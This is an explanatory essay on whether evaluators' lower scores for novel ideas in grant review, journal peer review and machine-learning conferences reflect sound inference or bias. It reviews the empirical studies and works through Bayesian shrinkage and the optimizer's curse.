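# Novelty Penalties in Evaluation: Reasonable Discount or Bias?

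## What a novelty penalty is and three ways to explain it

A novelty penalty occurs when an evaluator scores a more novel idea lower than a familiar one whose other observable features are equal. Much of the research on it concerns science, where experts allocate grant money and journal space. The issue also comes up wherever people rate ideas before knowing how they will turn out, as with new products and other creative work. Some researchers regard the penalty as prejudice against the unfamiliar, while others think it may be prudent because many novel ideas fail.

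Suppose a reviewer for a medical funder reads two proposals on the same disease. The applicants have similar records, the plans are equally clear, and either project would help patients if it worked. One uses a method that other laboratories have used for years, while the other combines two techniques for the first time. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewer gives the familiar proposal a 7 and the novel one a 5. The two-point difference is the novelty penalty, and whether it is a mistake depends on the reason for it.

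### Basic terms

Novelty is how far an idea departs from what people have done before. Because even radical ideas reuse old parts, researchers often measure novelty by how rare the combination of parts is. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, did this for grant proposals at an American medical school. A librarian tagged each proposal with keywords from the fixed vocabulary the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The researchers then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with N keywords has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so one with twelve keywords, about the average, has 66. If 11 of those pairs are new, the share is one sixth.

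*Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes some of the many other measures of novelty. Some identify pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, some date the ideas a paper builds on, and some compare its wording with all earlier texts. A related index, disruption, depends on how later papers cite a work, so evaluators could not have known it when they judged the work. Two studies of "novel" research may therefore measure rather different things.

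The base rate is the share of ideas of a given kind that succeed, known before anyone looks at a particular one. If a method has worked in about 20% of earlier projects, the base rate for the next project that uses it is about 20%.

Spread is how widely the true values of ideas of one kind vary, usually expressed as a standard deviation. Two kinds of idea can have the same average value but very different spreads. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, Franzoni and Stephan (2021) propose that reviewers should score the value of a possible finding, say from 0 to 100, separately from its probability. If failure counts as zero, a project with a 10% chance of a finding worth 90 and a project with a 90% chance of a finding worth 10 both have an expected value of 9. The standard deviation is 27 for the first project and 3 for the second.

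Rating noise is random error in an evaluator's estimate of an idea's value. Boudreau and colleagues model a score as true quality plus an error term. Noise is separate from spread, which is how much the ideas themselves vary in value, so disagreement between two reviewers about one proposal doesn't show that proposals of its kind vary widely in value. Noise in grant review can be very large. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores varied more between reviewers than between submissions.

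Calibration is how closely evaluators' scores or probabilities match the outcomes that follow. If a calibrated reviewer gives each of many projects a 20% chance of success, about 20% of them succeed. A reviewer can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on novel work, because excessive harshness toward novel proposals and excessive leniency toward familiar ones can cancel out on average.

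### Novelty, risk and ambiguity

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, argue that novelty and risk are different, though people often treat them as the same. Risk here means uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. In their example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in 1984 that a bacterium, *H. pylori*, causes stomach ulcers, against decades of medical opinion that blamed stress and acid. The hypothesis was highly novel, but the test was straightforward. Marshall and Warren identified the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some himself and showed that it caused gastritis. By contrast, other scientists thought Judah Folkman's early findings on angiogenesis (the growth of new blood vessels) and its role in cancer were highly uncertain and hard to build on, and few of them took up the work for over a decade.

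Familiar work can be risky too. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of James Allison, who had spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that dampens the immune response. By the mid-2000s, other immune treatments for cancer had done badly, clinicians were sceptical and drug companies were uninterested. Allison took a risk by continuing the same line of research, which led to an approved drug in 2011 and a share of a Nobel Prize in 2018.

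The distinction between novelty and risk also shows up in funding records. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied more than 100,000 funding cycles of the standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research. The NIH renewed riskier grants less often, on each of four measures of risk, but renewed grants for more novel work more often. Every project had already won a grant, so the result doesn't show how novel ideas fare at the first application. Still, it is a good reason to doubt any study that measures novelty and draws conclusions about risk, or the reverse.

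The economist Frank Knight used "risk" in 1921 to mean odds that someone can measure. Franzoni and Stephan use the word more broadly, as most scientists do, and keep "ambiguity" for cases in which nobody knows enough to put a meaningful number on the odds. They imagine two proposals that a reviewer gives the same 20% chance of success. One estimate is based on a known method that has worked in about 20% of cases, and the other is a guess. If the possible findings are equally valuable, the expected values and standard deviations are identical, yet experiments suggest that most people would prefer the proposal with the known odds. Similarly, people would rather draw a marble from an urn that is half red and half black than from one that one expert calls all red and another calls all black. Psychologists and economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

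Real proposals can be ambiguous in this way. When Francis Halzen and his colleagues proposed to detect neutrinos with instruments sunk in the Antarctic ice, there was no record of similar telescopes to provide a base rate. In their original proposal to the US National Science Foundation, they assumed they would have to drill to about 500 metres, which was wrong by 1,000 metres. But unknown odds are not necessarily poor odds, and further work can often make them known. In 1988, the foundation gave the team an early award of $50,000 to study the optical quality of the ice.

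### Three parts of a penalty

The two points that the novel proposal lost can come from three places. Let W be what an idea is worth, meaning the average true value of ideas that look like this one to a well-informed reader. Let D be the amount an evaluator takes off because the outcomes vary widely or the odds are unknown. Let E be the evaluator's average error about ideas of this kind, positive for overrating and negative for underrating. Leaving noise aside, the score is W − D + E. Writing F for familiar and N for novel, the penalty is then

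(W_F − W_N) + (D_N − D_F) + (E_F − E_N).

The W bracket is the real difference in worth. If novel projects succeed less often and their successes are not valuable enough to make up for it, a lower score is accurate. This bracket also includes shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards the average for similar ideas.

The D bracket concerns the evaluator's preferences. A reviewer may believe the two proposals are worth the same on average and still prefer the one with the narrower range of outcomes, out of risk aversion or loss aversion.

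The E bracket is misjudgement. The reviewer misunderstands the novel idea and would change the score if the misunderstanding were corrected. Boudreau and colleagues favour this explanation for the penalty they found. They cite research on expert judgement which suggests that experts' mental maps work well inside their field but fail when they extrapolate beyond it.

Ambiguity aversion is hard to classify. Franzoni and Stephan hold that people who prefer the known 20% to the guessed 20% are not mistaken, which would make this aversion a preference of the evaluator and place it in D. Boudreau and colleagues link it to the limits of human reasoning and treat it as a complement to their own account. It seems best to keep it in D, since the reviewer in the example has no false belief about either proposal, though a preference can still be a bad one to act on.

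A single low score gives only the total penalty, not its parts. A penalty of 2 might be all difference in worth, all dislike of spread or all misjudgement. It might also be 3 + 0 − 1, if the novel idea is worth three points less and the reviewer is indifferent to spread but overrates the idea by one point. In that case the penalty is too small. The usual way of scoring makes the parts even harder to separate. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that a reviewer who must express a project's impact in one number has to combine value and probability, so a possible breakthrough with a very low chance of success can get the same score as a modest project that will almost certainly work. NIH reviewers score five criteria separately but then choose an overall score, for which they can weigh the criteria as they like.

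Collecting more scores of the same kind does not solve the problem, because averaging over many reviewers removes noise but does not change the sum of the three brackets. Even with 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs in their medical-school experiment, Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that novel research has a lower expected value. Solving the problem requires a measure of how the ideas turned out, which rejection often makes impossible to obtain. According to figures they cite, applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research behind them.

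### Warranted discount and bias

Calling a penalty a bias assumes that the evaluator has departed from some standard. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. On this definition, rating noise is not bias, however large it is, because it has no direction. Bias also doesn't have to involve blame, since a coin can be biased.

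The natural standard for judging a novelty penalty is a well-informed evaluator with the right goal. The part of the penalty that this evaluator would also apply is a warranted discount, and the rest is bias. A penalty that reflects a real difference in worth is therefore warranted, while one that comes from a misjudgement is bias, even if the reviewer acted in good faith and with the best knowledge available. Whether a penalty that comes from a dislike of spread is warranted depends on the goal.

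Franzoni and Stephan compare this with investment, where the right amount of risk depends on the investor's goal. A programme for risky science could rank proposals by expected value alone, while a regular programme could also give some preference to projects with less variable outcomes. The same two-point penalty might then be warranted in the regular programme but partly a bias in the programme for risky science. Even a project's worth depends partly on the goal, since someone has to decide how much a new treatment counts relative to a new theory.

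So whether a novelty penalty is rational depends on whose goal is at stake, and the people involved in a funding decision often want different things. Panel members may fear that a programme with modest results will lose future support, and so, as Franzoni and Veugelers describe, they look for feasible plans and preliminary findings. Agencies are under pressure to show results quickly. Society may gain more from a few breakthroughs, and a large funder with many largely independent projects can absorb failures that would close a single laboratory. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that a penalty on risk may be appropriate given the political constraints on public funders, but report evidence that the penalty is larger than someone concerned only with social benefit would choose.

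Funding procedures can build in preferences that scientists don't share. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) ran a choice experiment with active biomedical researchers, who tended to favour projects on which reviewers disagreed. Agencies typically average reviewers' scores, which puts such projects at a disadvantage against those that every reviewer rates fairly high. The timing of review also matters. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it*, Gross and Bergstrom used ideas from the theory of forecasting to argue that reviewing finished work and reviewing plans push scientists towards different questions. The two kinds of review could therefore encourage different kinds of science even when evaluators do both well.

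### The main positions

There are four main views of the novelty penalty:

- Novel ideas do worse on average, or are harder to read, and evaluators who mark them down are making a sound inference from base rates.
- Novel ideas may be worth as much on average, but their outcomes vary more, and it is reasonable for an evaluator to be cautious about that.
- Evaluators systematically misjudge novel ideas and score them below their true prospects.
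- No general penalty exists, and what researchers have found in some settings does not hold across evaluation as a whole.

The first three explanations can all be partly true of the same score. The last concerns whether there is a penalty to explain, and its best-known support comes from journals. The University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) describes a study led by Misha Teplitskiy that found no bias against novel papers in peer-review data from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. But the absence of a penalty does not by itself show that evaluators judge novelty correctly. Equal treatment is a mistake if the novel papers that reach a journal are, on average, better or worse than the conventional ones.

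## How large the penalty is, and where none appears

The best-known measurement of a novelty penalty comes from the medical-school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues. Karim Lakhani of Harvard worked on both this experiment and the study of 49 journals, but the two had opposite results.

### The medical-school experiment

The experiment was part of a real competition for seed grants, which pay for early work on an idea. The university invited its staff and outsiders to propose ideas about endocrine-related disease. It received 150 proposals, 72 of them from inside the university. The proposals averaged six pages, and each had a single author. The twelve best ideas each won $2,500 and became the basis for a second round with $1 million in grants.

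The researchers recruited 142 members of the medical faculty as evaluators, with an average of 101 publications each. About a third had published on the disease, a third had not but had coauthored papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each evaluator received 15 proposals at random, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 14 scores per proposal. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it, and applicants did not know who the evaluators were. Evaluators rated only how much impact the idea would have on disease care, patients or research, from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

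The researchers ranked the proposals by novelty, measured as the share of new keyword pairs. After adjustment for other features, moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64), or about one standard deviation of the scores. A proposal one standard deviation above another in novelty would score about 0.8 points lower. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the work, reported that the same difference in novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places among the 150 proposals.

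The relationship between novelty and scores was also nonlinear. At low levels of novelty, scores rose as proposals became more novel, so these evaluators did not object to novelty as such. The overall decline came largely from the most novel fifth of proposals.

### What the controls do to the estimate

Researchers can't randomize how novel a proposal is, even when they randomize who evaluates it, so a novel proposal may also have a stronger author or a more fashionable topic. Boudreau and colleagues therefore adjusted for each evaluator's general severity, the topic keywords, the author's publications and citations, and features of the text such as its length and number of references. They had the necessary information only for applicants from their own university, which left 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, or roughly 50 proposals at 14 scores each. All the scores for a given proposal share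 the same novelty value, so the estimate depends on far fewer independent cases than the number of pairs suggests.

Without any controls, the estimate was only −0.25, with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no difference between the raw scores of novel and familiar proposals. The large estimate appears only in comparisons between proposals that are alike in topic, author record and format. If the adjusted estimate is right, the more novel proposals tended to have other features that evaluators liked, and these offset most of the penalty for novelty.

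Adding controls generally made the estimate more negative, and a fuller set of measures of the author's record took it to −3.10. Boudreau and colleagues find this reassuring, because if the features they could not observe work in the same way as the ones they could, the true penalty is at least as large as they report. That inference is reasonable but not safe, because controls can also remove benefits that come from novelty. Suppose an unusual combination of techniques lets an applicant work on a topic that evaluators consider important. Controlling for topic would then remove that benefit from the estimate and overstate the net penalty for novelty.

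The two figures also measure different things. The −2.67 estimates the novelty penalty itself, with other observable features held equal. The −0.25 is closer to how novel proposals fared in the competition. If a funder had treated −2.67 as the actual shortfall and added up to 2.67 points to proposals according to their novelty, the most novel ones would have ended up more than two points ahead of the least novel.

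### Why Boudreau and colleagues favour misjudgement

The case for misjudgement depends on ruling out other explanations, and much of it relies on a second result. The researchers measured how far each proposal was from the evaluator's own field by comparing its keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. Evaluators closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because evaluators were assigned at random, the evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence for the novelty effect.

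One alternative explanation is self-interest. Evaluators might promote work that resembles their own, or hold back competitors. Boudreau and colleagues argue that either motive would have led evaluators to treat work close to their own field and work close to the existing literature similarly. But evaluators gave lower scores to work close to their field and higher scores to work close to the literature. They also did not react more strongly to novel proposals in their own field, where a competitor would be most threatening. Seniority and gender made no detectable difference to how evaluators responded to distance.

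Another possible explanation, that novel proposals are harder to read, does not match the scores. Evaluators would then make larger errors in both directions, so scores would vary more without falling on average. Instead, novel proposals scored lower on average, and their scores varied no more than those of familiar ones. Caution about uncertainty also fits poorly, because evaluators from outside the field knew less and should have been more cautious, yet they gave higher scores. The remaining explanation is misjudgement, which fits the pattern of results because experts are used to moderate novelty and only the largest departures would exceed their knowledge.

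The earlier version adds that a belief that novel projects were less feasible could account for only a minority of the penalty. This makes it harder to explain the low scores as predictions that the projects would fail.

Still, nobody measured how good the proposals were, and each step of the argument is open to doubt. The prediction about harder reading assumes that evaluators report their raw impression. An evaluator who is unsure of that impression, and adjusts it towards a lower average for novel work, would give lower scores even without misunderstanding the proposal. Boudreau and colleagues accept that aversion to unknown odds could explain the novelty result, but they wonder why evaluators did not also mark down work far from their own field.

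Boudreau and colleagues concede that novel work may really have lower expected outcomes, but they argue that the true value of novel proposals varies more, so scores reflecting true quality should have varied more too. This argument isn't very strong, because a score given in advance reflects what the evaluator expects. Twenty proposals that are each unlikely to succeed can have similar prospects even if their eventual results differ enormously. Boudreau and colleagues themselves ask whether evaluators can perceive this potential for variation beforehand.

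### Novel papers at 49 journals

The journal study that the University of Michigan reported has a larger sample and a different result. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. For every pair of journals in a manuscript's reference list, they compared how often papers cited the two together with how often this would happen by chance. They measured a manuscript's novelty by its most unusual pairs (the 10th percentile) and its conventionality by its typical pairs (the median), so a manuscript can score high on both if most of its pairs are standard and a few are very rare.

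Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 8.6. The average acceptance rate in the sample was 32%. Conventionality helped much more, as journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth. The manuscripts that did best generally combined a few unusual connections with a familiar base. At *Cell*, however, more conventional submissions did worse.

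Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts to reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and 14.5 points more often at *Cell*. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reviews, they also accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often, and 18.1 points more often at *Cell*.

The reviewers were closer to neutral. They recommended accepting the manuscript or inviting a revision about 64% of the time, and across the whole sample this share varied little with novelty. At the physics journals, it was 5.8 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts. The journal data therefore show no general penalty from expert reviewers, who are the natural comparison with the medical evaluators, but little evidence of a general preference for novelty either.

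It is hard to tell from these data whether the reviewers or the editors judged better. Editors may have corrected an undervaluation by reviewers, or they may have wanted papers that would attract attention. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that more novel manuscripts received more citations in the first year. In a smaller sample with five years of citations, more novel manuscripts received fewer, though both this result and the corresponding one for conventionality changed with the choice of controls. The researchers also used the reviewers' recommendations as a measure of quality, which can't reveal an error that the reviewers share.

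The larger difficulty is missing papers. The researchers needed a published reference list to calculate novelty, so they had to drop submissions they could not trace to a published paper. At *Cell*, this removed 46.1% of rejected submissions and 4.9% of accepted ones. The physics data shrank from 44,350 submissions to 6,785, largely for similar reasons. If novel manuscripts rejected by *Cell* were less likely than other rejected manuscripts to be published elsewhere, the data would leave out the novel papers that fared worst, and the advantage of novelty would look too large.

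Teplitskiy and colleagues compared the submitted and published versions of 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts. The novelty scores of the two versions correlated at 0.75, and novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. This is good evidence that revisions did not create the link between novelty and acceptance, but weaker evidence about manuscripts with no published version, because all 2,778 had one.

### Proposals and finished work

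One explanation for the conflict is that the medical evaluators judged ideas while the journals judged results. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) give a model in which this difference matters even if every reviewer reasons correctly. They assume that research is valuable when it changes what scientists believe. An experiment's expected value is then the average value of the changes in belief its possible outcomes would cause, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so it depends on whose probabilities are used.

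Consider an experiment that will settle whether a claim is true. The scientist who wants to run it thinks the claim is 90% likely, and everyone else thinks it is 20% likely. Gross and Bergstrom's main example uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, which makes the value of a change in belief equal to the square of its size. If the claim is true, the others move from 0.2 to 1, a change worth 0.8² = 0.64. If it is false, they move from 0.2 to 0, which is worth 0.04. The expected values are then

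- for the scientist, 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.58;
- for the reviewers of her proposal, 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

An experiment on a claim that everyone considers 50% likely is worth 0.25 to both sides, so the scientist prefers the first experiment and the reviewers prefer this one. A conclusive test of a claim that reviewers believe with probability r is worth r(1 − r) to them, which is highest when r is one half. Reviewers of a finished paper, however, already have the evidence. If the first experiment's claim turned out to be true, they value that evidence at 0.64.

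In this model, reviewers mark down the bolder proposal because they expect the experiment to confirm what they already think, not because they dislike risk or misunderstand the proposal. The accuracy of the lower score depends on whether their 20% or the scientist's 90% was closer to the truth, which the model does not specify. Extreme dissent also goes unrewarded in the model. When a community is almost certain and an experiment is less than conclusive, the community's members will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke, so even a scientist who wants to surprise them avoids such questions.

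The instructions to reviewers matter too. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a definitive test for life on Mars, in a field where 70% of researchers are sure there is none and the other 30% are sure there is. In their example, changing a researcher's mind is worth 1. Reviewers who consider only what they would learn themselves value the test at 0, since each expects to be proved right. Reviewers who consider what their colleagues would learn value it at 0.42 on average (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Funders often don't say which approach they want.

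Some evidence suggests that scientists hold back when they need approval in advance. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of researchers who had received Fast Grants, a private source of rapid funding for COVID-19 research. Of these researchers, 78% said that steady, unrestricted funding would lead them to change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said it would lead them to pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

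The model concerns claims that reviewers find improbable, but Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by rare combinations of keywords. A new combination may raise a question on which nobody has a firm opinion, and reviewers in the model would like such a proposal. The model therefore explains the novelty penalty only to the extent that reviewers doubt the ideas that count as novel by this measure.

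Researchers with finished work also have more chance to make their case. In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* along with their reviews. Among highly novel papers, those with stronger promotional language in the introduction received more positive assessments of their novelty. All of the papers studied had been accepted, so the result may not hold for rejected papers.

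### Other grant competitions

If the stage of review matters, other funders should also show a penalty, and several do. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises the main studies. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan examined applications to the European Research Council, a large funder of basic research. Applicants with a record of risky publications, identified by their novelty, won grants less often than those without one. This held for both early-career applicants and researchers with highly cited papers. Ayoubi and colleagues found that scientists with more novel work received lower ratings and fewer awards in a Swiss programme.

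These studies extend the evidence beyond one medical school, but they concern a slightly different penalty. They classify applicants by their previous work, whereas Boudreau and colleagues classified the proposals and hid the applicants' names. A panel might mistrust an unconventional researcher whose new plan is ordinary, or welcome a novel plan from someone with a conventional record.

Other results don't fit a uniform penalty. In Japan, Wang and colleagues compared research funded through competitions with research funded from institutions' own budgets. The competitively funded research was more novel on average, but this held only for high-status scientists, and among low-status scientists it was less novel. The comparison covers only funded work, so it can't show whom the competitions turned away. The NIH renewed grants more often when the work was more novel. Renewal panels can look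 at several years of results, so they are partly reviewing finished work.

### Different measures of novelty

The results may also conflict because the two studies measured novelty differently. Both used combinations, but the medical school study measured whether a pair was occurring for the first time, while the journal study measured how rare the pair was. Ke and colleagues treat these as separate types of measure.

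The medical-school measure is the share of pairs that are new, so a proposal that scores very high has a small share of familiar ones. At the journals, a manuscript like this could rank high in novelty and low in conventionality, and low conventionality was a serious disadvantage. Reviewers in both places may therefore have reacted badly to work with too little in it that they recognised. At the journals, the chance of acceptance also fell by 4.6 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the number of different journals a manuscript drew on, relative to its length.

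This can't be the whole explanation. Boudreau and colleagues obtained similar results when they counted new pairs instead of measuring their share. The editors of *Cell* were also 10.2 percentage points less likely to send the most conventional manuscripts to reviewers.

A journal can accept novel work readily and still take longer to publish it. Liang, Mao and Li (2023), in *Bias against scientific novelty*, measured novelty with disruption, the index based on later citations, in 778,345 articles from 1,159 biomedical journals. They found that more novel articles took longer to go from submission to publication. Prestigious authors and institutions usually waited less, but this advantage shrank as novelty increased. Delay is a milder penalty than rejection, and careful checking of unfamiliar claims could cause it. The study also excludes rejected manuscripts.

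### Who submits

Evaluators see only what people choose to send them. The medical competition offered a cash prize for six-page proposals, which take little effort to write, so it could attract half-formed ideas. By the time a manuscript reaches *Cell*, the work has usually been funded and carried out, and the researchers have overcome their own doubts about it. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that novel ideas may have lower average quality at the proposal stage, and that researchers who don't account for this will mistake a penalty on quality for a penalty on novelty.

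Selection could also hide a penalty at journals. If scientists expect a hard reception for novel work, they may submit it only when it is unusually good, and a modest advantage for novel papers might then be smaller than they deserve. Separating these possibilities would require following the same ideas from proposal to publication, including those that failed on the way, which neither study does.

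### Machine-learning conferences

Research on machine learning papers can partly avoid the problem of missing rejections because one of the field's main venues, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes the scores and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Its reviewers judge finished papers, so Gross and Bergstrom's account gives no reason to expect a strong penalty.

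Reviewers there don't mark down papers they consider novel. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) includes a sample of papers that reviewers at the 2022 and 2023 conferences had rated high or low in technical novelty. The conference accepted 88 of the 100 rated high and rejected 99 of the 100 rated low. For novelty in the empirical results, the figures were 95 and 99. But the same reviewers rated novelty and recommended acceptance or rejection. A reviewer who likes a paper may call it novel for that reason, and one who misunderstands an original paper may call it derivative. The figures are therefore consistent with a large penalty on novelty that reviewers fail to recognise.

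Measuring novelty by topic depends less on reviewers' opinions. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. In ten fast-growing topics, such as agents built on language models, the average acceptance rate was 40.5% in 2025 and 32.5% in 2026. In ten established topics with little or no growth, it was about 28% and 25%. Papers on new topics clearly did not fare worse, but a paper on a new topic may not contain a new idea. Submissions on one fast-growing topic, test-time scaling, rose from 34 to 323 in a year, and many of them probably resembled one another.

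Xu and colleagues also found that acceptance rates for papers with similar scores differed by topic. In 2026, among papers with an average score of about 5, the typical gap in acceptance rates between two topics was 6 percentage points. They suggest that reviewers may judge novelty against the work they usually see, so a paper that looks original in a mature area might look ordinary in a fast-moving one. Their data do not establish this, but if true, it would make novelty ratings hard to compare across a conference.

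*From Replication to Redesign* (2025) describes a system that ranks papers with GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. The paper compares the system's top-ranked papers with those human reviewers placed in the top tiers, measuring how far each abstract was from the most similar one at the same conference. At every conference studied, the distance was greater for the reviewers' choices. The reviewers were thus more open to unusual topics than this system was, but without a comparison to all submissions, the result can't show whether they favoured or penalised such topics overall.

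Novel papers could also lose out indirectly, if they divided reviewers and the conference preferred consensus. ICLR does seem to prefer consensus. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) found in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* that among papers with borderline average scores, the accepted ones had typically caused less disagreement. But it is doubtful that novel papers divide reviewers more, at least at journals, where Teplitskiy and colleagues found about the same amount of disagreement at every level of novelty.

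Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, measured the disruptiveness of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 by how far the research that followed each paper differed from the research it was built on. This was possible for 62% of the 36,113 submissions. The correlation between reviewers' scores and later disruptiveness was no larger than 0.005 in either direction, and accepted and rejected papers were about equally disruptive on average. Reviewers neither penalized nor rewarded disruptive papers, perhaps because they could not tell from a submission how much it would change later work. The data have a gap similar to the one in the journal study, since the papers Huang could not trace were mostly rejected ones that their authors never posted elsewhere.

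Huang also picked out papers that proved highly disruptive after weak or divided reviews, and ICLR had rejected 83.7% of them. This is weak evidence of a penalty, because papers could qualify for the group by having low scores, and the conference rejects about 70% of all submissions.

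## The case that the discount is sound inference

The low scores for novel proposals in the medical-school experiment could be a sound inference from base rates. A reviewer's impression is a noisy sign of quality, so she should combine it with the record of similar ideas. If that record is worse for novel ideas, or if reviewers judge them less reliably, she will often be right to score a promising novel idea below her first impression.

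The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example of this reasoning in a comment on *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), an essay by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, in a population with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best guess for their score on a second test is lower than 150. Very few people are that far above average, so the first score probably includes some luck.

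### Combining an impression with a base rate

The calculation is simplest when true values and rating errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves). For ideas of one kind, let m be the average true value and t the standard deviation of true values. Let x be the value that the proposal alone suggests to the evaluator for one idea, and s the standard deviation of the rating errors.

Before she reads the proposal, her best estimate is m, with a variance of t². The reading on its own would give x, with an error variance of s². Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the more precise one counts for more:

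best estimate = (m/t² + x/s²) ÷ (1/t² + 1/s²).

Multiplying the top and bottom by t²s² and rearranging gives

best estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = t²/(t² + s²).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. When the noise is small compared with the real differences between ideas, w is close to 1 and the evaluator can take her reading almost at face value. As the noise grows relative to those differences, w falls toward 0 and she should score every idea of that kind closer to the average.

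Suppose familiar ideas have an average of m = 5, a spread of t = 1 and noise of s = 1. Then w = 0.5, and a familiar idea that she reads as an 8 is worth 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. Suppose novel ideas have a lower average, m = 4. If t = 2 and s = 4, then w = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and a novel idea that she reads as an 8 is worth 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8. If t = 4 and s = 2, then w = 0.8 and the same reading is worth 7.2.

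| Kind of idea | m | t | s | w | Best estimate for a reading of 8 | Best estimate for a reading of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Novel, mostly noise | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Novel, mostly true spread | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

People who call novel ideas "high variance" could mean either of the novel rows. If they mean that evaluators make large errors when judging novel ideas, a promising novel idea should get a discount, here 1.7 points. If they mean that the true values of novel ideas vary widely, a promising one can merit a premium, here 0.7 points, even though novel ideas are worth less on average.

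One evaluator's raw readings can't separate the two cases, because their total variance, t² + s², is 20 in both. Separating them takes at least two evaluators who read the same ideas. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the correlation between their readings equals w. In the medical-school experiment, Boudreau and colleagues found that differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, which would put w for a single score at roughly 0.26. A score two points above the average should then raise the estimate by about half a point. Even half a point may be too much, because the calculation counts any misunderstanding that evaluators share as real quality.

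### What noise alone can justify

Shrinkage pulls both high and low estimates towards the average. In the table, a reading of 2 rises to 3.5 for the familiar idea and to 3.6 for the noisy novel one. The novel idea ends up slightly ahead, despite its lower base rate, because the evaluator has less reason to trust her bad impression of it. Ord accepts this and says he would adjust below-average estimates upward.

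So noise does not justify a uniform markdown. If readings are right on average, the readings for all ideas of a kind average m, and so do the shrunken scores, however large the noise. The average penalty across a set of proposals is therefore the difference between the base rates of the two kinds. More noise only pulls the scores of novel ideas closer to m, lowering the high ones and raising the low ones.

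This limits how much of the medical-school result the argument can explain, because the estimated penalty of 2.67 points is an average, not a figure for the most promising proposals. Even if the most novel proposals are harder to judge, sound inference accounts for the whole penalty only if they are also worth 2.67 points less on average than the least novel proposals with the same observable features.

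A difference in base rates can justify a fixed markdown, but the markdown should be smaller than the difference in averages. If two kinds of idea have the same w, the estimates for two ideas with equal readings should differ by (1 − w) times the difference in their averages. With w = 0.5 and averages one point apart, the novel idea should lose half a point. Taking off the full point would ignore what the evaluator learned by reading the proposal.

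### The optimizer's curse

Noise matters most among the best-looking ideas, which are the ones that compete for money. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to be worth less than estimated. This happens even when each estimate is right on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

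Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who believes the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the average disappointment would be about 2.04.

Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had put the expected disappointment at 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart. The corrected figure is 0.54, and the best option ranks first 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

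*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the error is in the payoff the chooser expects, and that the choice may still be good. The discussion below the post compares this error with the winner's curse, in which the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

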